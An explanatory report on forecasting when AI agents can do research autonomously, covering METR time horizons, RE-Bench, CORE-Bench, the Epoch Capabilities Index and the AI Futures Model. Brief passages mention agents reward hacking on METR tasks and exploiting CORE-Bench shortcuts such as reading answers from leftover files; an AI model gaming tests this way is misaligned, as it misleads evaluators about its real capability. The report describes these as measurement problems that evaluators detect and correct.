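# Forecasting when AI will be able to do research on its own: trends, expert judgement and what the gains measure

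## What is being forecast, and from what evidence

Forecasts of automated AI research try to predict the year in which an AI agent will be able to carry out a research project that takes a skilled person a day, a month or a year. The research is mostly on AI itself, such as designing, training and testing new models. The timing matters because many leading developers have committed to choose their safeguards according to measured capabilities, as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. AI that does AI research could also make later capabilities arrive sooner.

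A *model* is a trained neural network, such as GPT-5. An *agent* is a model combined with a *scaffold*, software that lets the model act over many steps by running its commands, returning the results and recording what has happened. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

### A research task, step by step

RE-Bench is a benchmark of seven machine-learning research problems from METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI agents can do. In one of them, the "scaling law experiment", the agent has to choose settings for a training run too large for it to try out. The run would use 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, which could train a wide network for few steps or a narrower one for more, and the best trade-off lies somewhere in between. The agent may only run trial trainings of less than 10¹⁶ operations, a fiftieth of the full size, and has to extrapolate from those. It submits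 a network width, a number of steps and a prediction of the resulting loss, which measures how badly the finished model predicts text. The score is the loss the submitted settings actually produce plus the error in the prediction, so lower is better.

Kwa and colleagues ran most of their models in a simple scaffold. The model writes one command, usually in Python or Bash, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits or the run reaches a preset usage limit. That limit is part of the agent's *inference budget*, which is the computing, tokens, money or attempts it may use on a task. Inference means running a model after it has been trained. In RE-Bench, an attempt can last up to eight hours, according to *Infrathon* (2026). For OpenAI's o1, which seemed to struggle with tools, METR switched to a more complex scaffold. There the model proposed six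 commands at every step and scored each one twice, and the scaffold executed the one with the highest average score.

Human experts worked on the same problems for eight hours and were told to get the best score they could. METR counts an agent's attempt as a success if it reaches the average score of the people who spent between seven and nine hours. Those people could use AI tools, so this threshold may be a little high.

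The other RE-Bench problems are set up the same way. In two of them, the agent speeds up a script that fine-tunes a language model or a small program for a graphics processor. In another, it starts with a model whose internal word representations have been scrambled and recovers as much of the model's performance as it can. In the remaining three, it builds a text-prediction model that uses no division or exponentiation, turns an old model (GPT-2) into a chatbot, or gets GPT-3.5 to solve programming-contest problems.

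HCAST, also from METR, is broader and mostly easier. It covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and *Think Fast* (2026) reports that the full set has 189 tasks in 78 families. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of the tasks, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster takes about eight hours. Each of these figures is the task's *human time*, which is the geometric mean of the times taken by the skilled people who completed it or, if nobody did, an estimate.

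*CORE-Bench* tests whether an agent can reproduce a published result from the study's own code and data. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) took 90 papers from computer science, social science and medicine and made three tasks of increasing difficulty from each. At the hardest level, the agent gets the code, the data and a file of instructions. It must install the right software, find and run the right command, and answer questions about the output. One wrong answer fails the task. The researchers chose only papers whose code they could run themselves, and they describe reproduction as easier than new research and a step towards it.

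### Milestones that are easy to confuse

Someone at METR picked the scaling-law question, supplied the machines and wrote the scoring rule before any agent started work. Benchmarks directly measure this kind of milestone, *success on well-specified tasks*. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks differ from ordinary work: a program can score them all, no other agents interfere, resources are rarely tight, a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt, and the environment changes only when the agent changes it. They project a date for "one-month" AI, meaning an agent that succeeds at half of the software tasks of this kind that take a person 167 working hours.

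The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR once gave contractors real issues from its own code repository. One issue took a contractor 81 minutes and the repository's maintainer five. Both were skilled, but the maintainer knew the code. The human times in these benchmarks are closer to the contractor's, so a "month-long task" may take much less than a month for the person who would normally do it.

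The *automated coder* is a more demanding milestone because it concerns a whole job. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as the full automation of coding, which in practice means AI that can take over the coding work of an AI company. The group's earlier milestone, the "superhuman coder" of AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, required a system to work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer and to implement experiments, but not to think of them or decide which to run first. The forecasters expected the first such system to have at least the research judgement of a median researcher at a leading laboratory, but they did not make this part of the definition.

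OpenAI has set two milestones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the first, a "research intern", as a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first milestone. People there still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The second milestone is an "automated AI researcher", with a target date of March 2028.

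The March 2028 date is clearer than the description of what should exist by then. The Information, covering the original announcement, described systems that can do "more advanced" AI research than an intern. eWeek's *OpenAI's Plan* quoted a description of "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". By September 2026, OpenAI was describing a researcher that works "under human supervision". One system could fit all three descriptions, for example by running a project alone while still answering to the person who chose it. But a forecaster judging whether the target was met would want to know how much supervision it allows.

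*AI research with no human part* is further off than any of these. OpenAI treats it separately, calling it full recursive self-improvement, and admits that it does not yet know how to get there safely. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence offers a usable test for something close to it. AI research counts as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire its entire technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. The same post warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Two forecasters can therefore agree on every fact about agents and still publish dates years apart, and a claim that "AI will do AI research by 2028" is nearly impossible to interpret unless its author says which milestone it refers to.

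### Trends and expert judgement

*Trend evidence* starts from the scores of past agents. A forecaster plots them against the models' release dates, fits a line, and reads off when the line will reach the milestone. The best-known scale for this is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task an agent should complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, according to a curve fitted to its record. Task length here means how long the task takes a human, not how long the agent runs. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* calls the horizon the longest task a model can complete, which is less precise than the method it then describes. An agent with a one-hour horizon at the 50% rate should fail about half the tasks of that length, and it may complete some longer ones.

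Kwa and colleagues estimated when models might reach a month-long horizon by starting from o1, a model from late 2024 with a horizon of 39 minutes. Eight doublings separate 39 minutes from a working month, so at 218 days per doubling, models would reach that horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. This date is far more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in the current horizon. If METR had overstated every horizon by a factor of two, the date would be 0.6 years later, but if each doubling took twice as long as it used to, the date would be 4.8 years later.

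*Expert elicitation* means collecting forecasts from people by a set procedure. Everyone gets the same question, with its terms defined, and answers with a probability or a date. The organisers then usually report the median. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a pilot study of this kind. Participants estimated the probability that, in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are skilled generalist forecasters. People can take account of things no benchmark records, such as chip supply or experiments that take months to yield an answer. However, an outsider can't check a forecaster's hunch the way they can check a line fitted to data. Expert forecasts are also not independent of the trend evidence,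 since a forecaster on a panel has probably seen the trend charts.

### Why a higher score is hard to read

A higher benchmark score can come from a better model, a better scaffold, a larger inference budget or a different *task mix*, meaning the kinds and lengths of task that count and their proportions. One RE-Bench problem tests only improvements to the scaffold. The agent writes prompts and software around an unchanged GPT-3.5 to help it solve more programming problems.

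CORE-Bench shows how large these effects can be. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran recent agents on a corrected set of 39 of its hardest tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 37 of them in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding scaffold. At the same reasoning setting, it solved only 20 in CORE-Agent, the scaffold that Siegel and colleagues wrote for the benchmark. Anyone who saw only the second result would place GPT-5.4 well behind the older GPT-5, which solved 33 in Codex CLI. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Agent, so the scaffold is not simply a bad one. The previous model, Opus 4.5, solved 32 in the same scaffold. Forecasters would like to see more comparisons like this one, which changes the model and keeps the scaffold.

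The budget mattered less here. When Nadgir and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high, its score in Codex CLI went from 36 to 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both scores were close to the maximum, so there was little left to gain. The older version of the task set contained 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file left over from an earlier run. An agent that relied on those shortcuts would score lower on the corrected set even if the agent itself had not changed.

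A forecast depends on which of these gains can continue. Fixing a bad match between a model and its scaffold helps only once, and further gains need a better scaffold. Budgets can grow for a while, but a company seems unlikely to spend much more on an agent than it would pay a person for the same result. A change in the mix of tasks does not make the agent any better. New model generations look like the steadiest source of gains, but they also depend on money. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million, with projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

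Forecasters therefore want to know the *generation-linked gain*, the part of an improvement that remains when only the model changes and the scaffold, inference budget and tasks stay fixed. Published trends seldom isolate it. For example, METR's series switches scaffolds at o1, so the o1 data point reflects both the new model and the new scaffold.

### Four ways to a date, and three disputes

Some forecasters extend the measured trend unchanged and leave the burden of proof to anyone who predicts a departure from it. Others build the trend into a larger calculation, adding their own estimates for what it leaves out, such as how much coding agents will speed up the research that produces their successors. A third group asks panels of experts and superforecasters, and gives weight to how much their answers differ. Others look mainly at the research that agents already do inside AI companies,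 where the work is real but the company that reports the results usually also sells the agent.

Much of the difference between forecasters' dates comes from three disputes. The first is over how much of a measured gain comes from the new model generation and how much from the scaffold and budget around it. The second is over whether a different choice of tasks would have produced a different trend. The third is over whether progress has sped up and, if so, whether AI's own contribution to research is the cause. Acceleration matters most for forecasts about the longest projects, because a doubling time that keeps shrinking gives a much earlier date for a year-long project than a constant one does.

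## The case for extending the measured trend

The simplest way to forecast when AI will be able to do research on its own is to extend the trend in METR's time horizons unchanged. Forecasters who do this don't need a theory of why agents improve. They point out that the horizon has kept doubling through several changes in how companies build models. Their dates depend on how METR measures a horizon and on which period of past data they extend.

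### How METR turns task attempts into a horizon

METR first times paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on the tasks, generally under the same instructions as the agents. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. To also measure models from before 2023, they supplemented HCAST and RE-Bench with 66 tasks that take between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. On HCAST and RE-Bench, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, about half, so a 50% success rate for an agent is better than it sounds.

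Each agent then attempts every task several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's current procedure. Each run passes or fails. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, and correct the scores where necessary.

METR fits a separate curve to each agent's results. If *p* is the probability that the agent completes a task and *t* is the task's human time, the curve is

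logit(*p*) = *a* − *b* · log₂(*t*)

The logit is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A higher *a* means a more capable agent. Every doubling of human time lowers the logit by *b*, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight, so a higher *b* means the odds fall more steeply as tasks get longer. Logistic regression finds the *a* and *b* that best match the passes and failures. Tasks from large families get less weight so many variants of one problem don't dominate the result.

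At a success rate of 50%, the odds are even and the logit is zero, so log₂(*t*) = *a*/*b* and the 50% horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*). At 80%, the odds are four to one and the logit is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((*a* − 1.39)/*b*). The ratio between the two horizons depends only on *b*.

For example, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80% on METR's original set of tasks. The first figure is 10.7 times the second, or 3.4 doublings. The logit changes by 1.39 over that range, so *b* is about 0.4 and *a* is about 3.3. The odds of success therefore fall by a third each time the task length doubles. The curve predicts that Opus 4.5 would complete 72% of one-hour tasks, 43% of eight-hour tasks and 11% of tasks that take a working month. The last figure is purely an extrapolation, because METR had no tasks anywhere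 near a month long.

The slope for Opus 4.5 is unusually gentle. Its 80% horizon is nearly eleven times shorter than its 50% horizon, while Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter. Opus 4.5 might have been oddly unreliable on short tasks, but the difference could also be noise. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared METR's method with one that uses the same slope, *b*, for every agent. The shared slope better predicted results held back from the fit. If a shared slope is right, the 50% and 80% horizons differ by the same factor for every agent, and both must double at the same rate.

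The two statisticians object more seriously to the straight line in the formula. When they let the data determine its shape, they found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who gives the early doublings full weight may be extending a trend that had an easy stretch in the middle.

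Outside that stretch, though, the relationship is close to straight. The latest growth lies outside it, so the easy stretch can't explain that growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of an hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours a year later. That is a doubling roughly every 97 days, although two noisy points can't establish a rate.

### The series and its doubling times

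The table gives part of METR's series on its newer, larger set of tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
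| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | beyond METR's reliable range |

The first five rows come from METR (2026), which re-estimated its horizons in January. Those figures would be somewhat different now because METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the corrected figure for Opus 4.6. The figure for Mythos Preview comes from *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will build software they used to buy. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks.

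METR calculates its intervals by resampling its data, first by task family, then by task, then by run, and repeating the fit on each sample. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 13 times the lower end because few tasks in the set are hard enough for the model, so the 12-hour estimate is very rough.

METR trusts the slope of the series more than any single horizon in it because all the models attempt many of the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be easier for AI than the time they take people would suggest, every model's horizon comes out too high by a similar factor. On a logarithmic scale, this raises the whole line without changing its slope.

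To find the slope, METR regresses the logarithm of the horizon on the release date. The main regression by Kwa and colleagues gave a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240. METR's January 2026 update gave three values, depending on where the data begin:

- With data since 2019, the horizon doubled every 196 days. For the oldest models, METR reused its earlier estimates.
- With data since 2023, it doubled every 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161.
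- With data since 2024, it doubled every 89 days. METR gave no interval for this figure.

Over a year, these rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. Malo and colleagues repeated the fit from 2023 with models released up to April 2026, leaving out any with a horizon above 16 hours. They got a doubling time of 129 days, with an interval of 102 to 154, so newer data barely changed the middle value. The 89-day figure is based on much less data, covering two years of models and a small number of record-holders.

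METR had stopped actively updating this series by October 2026, and its last point was Mythos Preview. On 20 November, METR published new measurements in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes an updated plot with much longer and more open-ended tasks, on which some capabilities still improve exponentially. The dates below start from the older series.

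### When the line reaches a month or a year

Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is 167 hours, which is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it will reach a working month 498 days after early February 2026, in June 2027. The table gives the same calculation for a 40-hour week and a 2,000-hour year. All its dates are extrapolated from Opus 4.6 at a 50% success rate, and METR has published none of them.

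| Doubling time | Data since | Working week | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2024 | July 2026 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | 2023 | September 2026 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 196 days | 2019 | January 2027 | February 2028 | January 2030 |

The choice of doubling time shifts the projected date for a one-month horizon by 13 months and for a one-year horizon by 26. At the two faster rates, the best models would have passed a 40-hour horizon by the autumn of 2026. METR's older tasks can't be used to check this, because they don't measure horizons reliably beyond 16 hours.

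The uncertainty about Opus 4.6's horizon affects the forecast month just as much. At the 131-day rate, a true horizon of 5 hours puts the date at the end of November 2027, while 66 hours puts it in July 2026, which has already passed. The interval for this one model therefore spans 16 months, even with the rate held fixed.

One way to avoid this is to start from the fitted line instead of the latest model. Malo and colleagues did that and got September 2027 for the working month, with a range from April 2027 to February 2028. Their doubling time is almost the same as the one that gives June 2027 above, but their date is three months later because their line puts a leading model's horizon at only about 7 hours in February 2026, and Opus 4.6 is above that. Starting from the line is safer if Opus 4.6 did well on METR's tasks by luck. But if progress has sped up, the line will underestimate current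 models, and the latest model is the better starting point. With the slower trend since 2019, their date for the working month is November 2028.

Requiring 80% success delays the forecast dates by a year or more. Malo and colleagues project that the 80% horizon will reach one month in September 2028 on the faster trend and August 2030 on the slower one. For a working year, the dates are January 2030 and August 2032. The 80% dates seem more relevant to someone who wants to hand over a project without checking the result, although one project in five would still fail.

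Kwa and colleagues originally extrapolated to a one-month horizon at 50% success between mid-2028 and mid-2031, which is later than all three one-month dates in the table. They called this extrapolation naive, and Malo and colleagues say theirs isn't a forecast, because the trend might not continue. People who quote the dates often leave out these caveats.

### Reaching past METR's range with the Epoch Capabilities Index

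Forecasters who want a horizon for models newer than Mythos Preview can try to infer one from another scale. The obvious candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. It uses item response theory, the statistics by which examiners compare pupils who sat different tests. In its basic form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

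score = σ(*s* · (*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that together best fit all the known scores. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the index can rank two models that never took the same test.

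METR's method looks much the same, except that METR fixes difficulty in advance by timing people, while Epoch AI infers it from the models' own scores. As Nguyen and Fithian explain, inferring difficulty this way lets the index combine many benchmarks but makes it harder to interpret. A point on the ECI has no meaning outside the index, unlike a two-hour horizon, which refers to tasks that take a person about two hours.

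A forecaster can convert ECI scores to METR horizons by regressing the logarithm of the horizon on the score, using models that have both. The slope gives the number of ECI points that correspond to one doubling of the horizon. Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. If, for example, five points correspond to one doubling, a model ten points above it would have an 80% horizon of about 12 hours.

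The conversion assumes that the relationship METR could observe below 16 hours also holds at longer horizons. It also assumes that new models improve across the benchmarks in the same proportions as old ones did. If a company trained its next model mostly on mathematics, the model's ECI score could rise, which would raise the inferred horizon even if the model were no better at long software tasks.

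Malo and colleagues had ECI scores for 12 models released in September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but decided against converting them to time horizons because the index doesn't measure working hours and the leading models' intervals overlap. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons inferred in this way are far longer than the research tasks agents manage inside OpenAI and Google. The ECI is still useful for checking whether progress continued after METR's series stopped, but it seems a weak basis for assigning a particular model a horizon in hours.

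### How earlier extrapolations turned out

Malo and colleagues also tested the trend's predictions for later models. They fitted the line only to leading models released in 2023 and 2024, then extended it and compared it with the eight leading models METR measured afterwards. All eight had longer horizons than predicted. The median model had 3.6 times the predicted horizon, or nearly two doublings more.

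This is less impressive than eight separate successes would be, because the eight models attempted the same tasks. If those tasks happen to suit recent models, all eight would beat the line for the same reason. Malo and colleagues also drew their line in October 2026, using a set of tasks that METR had revised that January, so no forecaster could have drawn exactly that line at the end of 2024.

The forecast that METR published in advance was also too low. At 207 days per doubling from o1's 39 minutes in December 2024, the best model of February 2026 would have had a horizon of about 2.7 hours. METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and even the lower end of its interval, 5 hours, is well above the prediction. The revision of the tasks in between explains only a little of this gap, since it raised the horizons of recent models by between 7% and 55%, while the measured horizon is more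 than four times the prediction.

A different kind of horizon passed its forecast even sooner. *Think Fast*, the 2026 study mentioned earlier, measured how models do when they have to answer without first writing out a chain of thought. Based on models released up to April 2026, it forecast that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a run of the same tasks on Astra, a model released that September. It estimates Astra's horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solves nearly everything in the set, but even its lower end is past the level forecast for 2028.

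So far, extending the trend has worked better than expecting a slowdown, but it has still given dates that were too late. This makes it hard for its defenders to choose which rate to extend. Recent models have improved faster than the rate with the longest history, a doubling every 196 to 207 days. The 89-day rate matches recent models better, but mostly because METR fitted it to them, and there has been little time to test it on anything else. A forecaster who had to choose one rate could reasonably choose the 131-day rate as a compromise, though nothing in the data shows that it is the right one.

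### Why trust a trend without knowing its causes?

The best argument for extending the trend is that it has already lasted for nearly 12 doublings. On METR's original tasks, GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in 2019 and o3 had one of 110 minutes in 2025, an increase by a factor of 3,300. During those years, companies first trained larger models on more text and then began using reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. A forecast built around the first method would have missed the second. A line through the results includes the effect of new methods, as long as they keep arriving. Similarly, Moore's law, the repeated doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, held through many changes in manufacturing technique.

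As the o1 forecast showed, correcting for overstated horizons delays the forecast date much less than assuming a slower doubling time does. Even if horizons on real software work were ten times shorter than METR's, every date would be only 14 months later at the 131-day doubling time. Kwa and colleagues argue that even with an error of that size, on their slower trend, in under a decade agents would be completing many software tasks that take people days or weeks.

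This only works if the error stays the same size as tasks get longer. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and METR timed a small and biased sample of people. If those faults affect all horizons equally, they barely change the forecast. But if the gap between benchmark tasks and real work widens as tasks get longer, the slope is wrong, and the forecast dates for month-long and year-long tasks could be off by far more than 14 months.

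Kwa and colleagues tested something close to this by rating their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the agent has limited resources or works in a changing environment. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar pace on the messier and less messy halves. The result is only mildly reassuring, because a program could score even the messier tasks.

Time horizons have also grown exponentially on tasks other than METR's own. Kwa and colleagues used published results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, and found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer. It also finds exponential trends, though the horizons differed widely and many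 of the benchmarks had less reliable data. These results make it less likely that METR's choice of tasks created the exponential growth, but they don't establish whether 70 or 143 days is the better estimate of the doubling time.

METR also tried other curves, but an exponential fitted models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise towards infinity at a definite date. An S-shaped curve would eventually level off, but its early part looks just like an exponential, so until growth starts to slow, tiny changes in the data can greatly change the predicted ceiling. METR had seen no sign of slowing, so it kept the exponential. That is a sensible default, although an exponential forecast can't predict a plateau.

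*How to game the METR plot* suggests that the exponential trend may be built into the method. METR assumes that success depends on the logarithm of task length, so solving one more long task tends to multiply a new model's horizon. METR also prefers to add models that seem likely to set a record, and developers are trying to improve on this kind of task. The post argues that these factors together make a steady doubling almost automatic.

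METR's method does not produce the exponential trend by itself. METR fits each agent's curve without using its release date, so if models had stopped improving in 2024, the same formula would have produced a flat line. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise the method in other respects, also conclude that the exponential growth is an empirical finding. But the logarithm does determine what counts as steady progress, because the horizon grows exponentially if *a* rises by the same amount every year while *b* stays fixed. Describing a steady rise in *a*, which is a fact about the models, as a doubling of human time is a choice of units. Someone who expects the next doubling to be as easy as the last is relying on that choice.

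The most serious objection to extending the trend is that the cause of its recent speed may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the computing that companies pay for. A company that raises that share from 1% to 50% gets fifty times as much reinforcement learning without buying more chips, but it can do this only once. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total computing.

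If this is right, the 89-day rate describes a one-off catch-up, and the rate since 2019 may be a better guide to the years after it. The trend data can't yet show whether this is the case, because a temporary boost and a lasting change look identical until the boost ends. The post's author still thinks the current pace points to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) within about three years at the median. Knowing the cause of a fast trend can therefore make a forecaster more cautious about later years without making them expect much slower progress in the near term.

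The trend can be useful without long extrapolations. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it estimated the 50% horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350, and described this as on trend. That helped it conclude that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement in terms of automating AI research. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.) The trend served as a baseline for one release, and a model far above it would have needed a closer look.

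### The limits METR itself sets

METR's staff interpret the time horizon more cautiously than many people who cite it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page with the chart, explains that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's full day of work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so the same model could have a horizon of hours in one field and seconds in another.

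An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its odds vary widely from task to task. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, when the model's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore help with only some of its failures. A month-long research project involves many different steps, and a single step of the kind the agent always fails could make the whole project fail.

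METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, although many employers would care about it most. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons do, but this is a guess, since it has little data at that level of reliability.

The chart isn't a complete record of the best models either. METR chooses which ones to evaluate, partly based on what it needs to judge risks, and each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. In early September 2026, METR still listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as models without a published horizon. A gap at the end of the series may only mean that METR's staff haven't had time to evaluate the missing models.

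For forecasts of AI research, the most important limit is that the tasks have to be ones a program can score. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than with automatic tests. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update included research tasks that call for judgement, and that models were weaker at these than at coding. In one of these tasks, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its employees considered none of the evaluations useful.

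## The case for combining trends with judgement

Extending METR's trend gives a date for a one-month horizon, but not for the automated coder. For that, someone has to judge how long a horizon the job requires, whether the next doublings will take as long as the last ones, and how much harder real work is than tasks a program can score. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo directs, put numbers on these judgements and run them through a model. Anyone who disagrees with a number can change it and see how the date moves.

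The gap between benchmarks and real work is easy to misjudge. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that agents' 50% horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources than on METR's tasks. Its author had previously expected a ratio of about 4. For tasks picked at random inside AI companies, the post estimates that horizons are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 3 corresponds to about six months of progress and a factor of 20 to about 17 months.

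### From ranges to a distribution of dates

The AI 2027 team published its first model in April 2025. Its inputs included the doubling time of METR's horizon, the gap between benchmarks and real work, and how much AI would help with its own development. The model predicted that a superhuman coder would arrive in December 2028. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave 2030 as his own median because he suspected the model had faults he hadn't found. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the forecast, expected the milestone to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

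The AI Futures Model, which replaced it in December 2025, relies on *effective compute*, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for software improvements that get more capability out of the same hardware. The forecasters estimate how fast effective compute will grow, given the supply of chips, the number of human researchers and AI's own contribution. They use METR's data to estimate how the 80% time horizon rises with effective compute. Then they judge what horizon an automated coder needs and estimate when the leading company will have enough effective compute to reach it. Later stages of the model cover superintelligence and the automation of *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

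Nobody knows these quantities exactly, so each forecaster gives a range for each one. A computer picks one value from each range, simulates progress with those values until the automated coder appears, and records the date. After many runs, the probability of reaching the milestone by a given year is the share of runs that reach it by then, and the median forecast is the date by which half of the runs have reached it.

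In August 2026, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, who had just joined the published forecasters, thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. His reasons included rough input data and "unknown unknowns". The final forecast therefore uses judgement twice, first in the ranges and then in correcting the result.

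The distribution has a long tail of late dates. If the automated coder doesn't arrive during the current boom, the numbers of chips and researchers will probably grow more slowly afterwards, so each further step will take longer. AI Futures Project forecasters have explained that a disappointing year could therefore leave them less certain about the date, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

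### Do the doublings get shorter?

A time horizon grows exponentially if every doubling takes equally long. It grows *superexponentially* if each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each one is shorter than the last by a fraction *d*, then *n* doublings take

*T* · (1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ) / *d*

With *T* at 4 months and *d* at 10%, the total can never exceed 40 months, however large *n* is, so the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. An infinite horizon would make sense for an agent that could do anything a person can, given enough time, because there would be no limit on the length of the tasks it could do. Longer projects may also demand fewer new skills. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, whereas going from a one-minute task to a one-hour task might require learning to plan.

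The table shows how much this assumption matters. Both columns start from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in April 2026 and assume the first doubling takes four months. The dates are only illustrative and leave out the rest of the AI Futures Model.

| Required 80% horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | May 2029 | May 2028 |
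| 3 working years | November 2029 | July 2028 |
| 10 working years | June 2030 | September 2028 |

If each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, the exact horizon an automated coder needs has little effect on the forecast date. A horizon of ten working years arrives only four months after a horizon of one. If doubling times stay constant, the gap is 13 months. A forecaster who is confident that growth is superexponential can therefore give a fairly precise date without knowing exactly what horizon is needed. But a few years of noisy horizon measurements can't distinguish a 10% shortening per doubling from none.

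METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model on this point. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and changing only the one that controls how the difficulty of successive doublings changes can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's model has eight parameters and doesn't use the time horizon in this way. In 2025 the blogger titotal made a similar criticism of the AI 2027 model, arguing that the shape of the curve and the choice of parameters drove its result.

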